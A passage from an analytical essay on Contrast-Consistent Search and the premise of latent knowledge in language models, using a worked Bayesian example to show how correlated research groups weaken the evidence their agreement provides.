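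Criticism came quickly, starting with Roger's replication in March 2023, but the vocabulary did not change. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) still describes its software as a package "to elicit latent knowledge from LLMs". Its co-authors include Mallen and Roger, who had both published evidence of the method's limits, so the wording does not show that the developers misunderstood CCS. But a newcomer who saw only the title could easily mistake the goal for an established ability.

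### Do two groups make the premise more credible?

ARC and the CCS researchers both assumed that a model may have knowledge that does not appear in its output but that people could extract from its internals. How much support the CCS researchers' agreement adds for this assumption depends on why they adopted it.

Suppose that a group judging the premise by itself would adopt it with a probability of 60% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning that a group has adopted it:

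new odds = old odds × Pr(adopts if true) / Pr(adopts if false)

Suppose the odds that the premise is true start out even, and one group's judgement that it is true doubles them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If a second group independently reaches the same judgement, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second group always follows the first, it would adopt the premise whether or not it was true, so its agreement leaves the odds at 2 to 1.

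Influence can also be partial. If the second group follows the first group half the time and otherwise judges for itself, its probability of adopting the premise is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the premise is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is false.

| How the second group decides | Factor it adds to the odds | Probability of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Separately from the first | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 80% |
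| Follows the first half the time | 0.8 / 0.65 ≈ 1.23 | 71% |
| Always follows the first | 1 / 1 = 1 | 67% |

Burns and colleagues knew ARC's report and had spoken with Christiano before publishing, so their agreement with ARC should count for less than a separate discovery, though the record doesn't show how much less. Even if Burns started before ARC published its report, both groups could draw on the same earlier arguments about models and human raters. A shared source weakens the evidence in the same way as direct influence, because an argument that was persuasive but wrong could have convinced both groups, and counting them separately would count that argument twice.

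Researchers may also adopt a premise they aren't confident is true because it lets them study an interesting problem. This would bring the 60% and 30% in the example closer together, so even the first group's choice would be weaker evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the dozens of people who wanted to work on CCS, since many had probably heard about it from one another. It also applies to CCS's critics. The probabilities Farquhar and colleagues gave are not an entirely separate judgement, since they thanked Burns, Christiano and Emmons for discussions or comments. But anyone can check their proofs without trusting the people who wrote them.

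Burns and colleagues found that unlabelled activations are often enough to sort answers into two groups that largely match "correct" and "incorrect". This result can be described without mentioning knowledge, so it does not depend on whether models have latent knowledge. The average accuracy would still be 71.2% if ARC had suggested the whole experiment. The caveats about random probes and test labels still apply, but they concern only how well the method works.

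The claim that the probe has found what the model knows depends on the premise. In the interview with Filan, Varma said it was unclear whether CCS detects knowledge or just whatever the model computes to choose its next token. To be confident that it was knowledge, he wanted CCS to beat zero-shot answering by a large margin, and the original lead was only 4 points.
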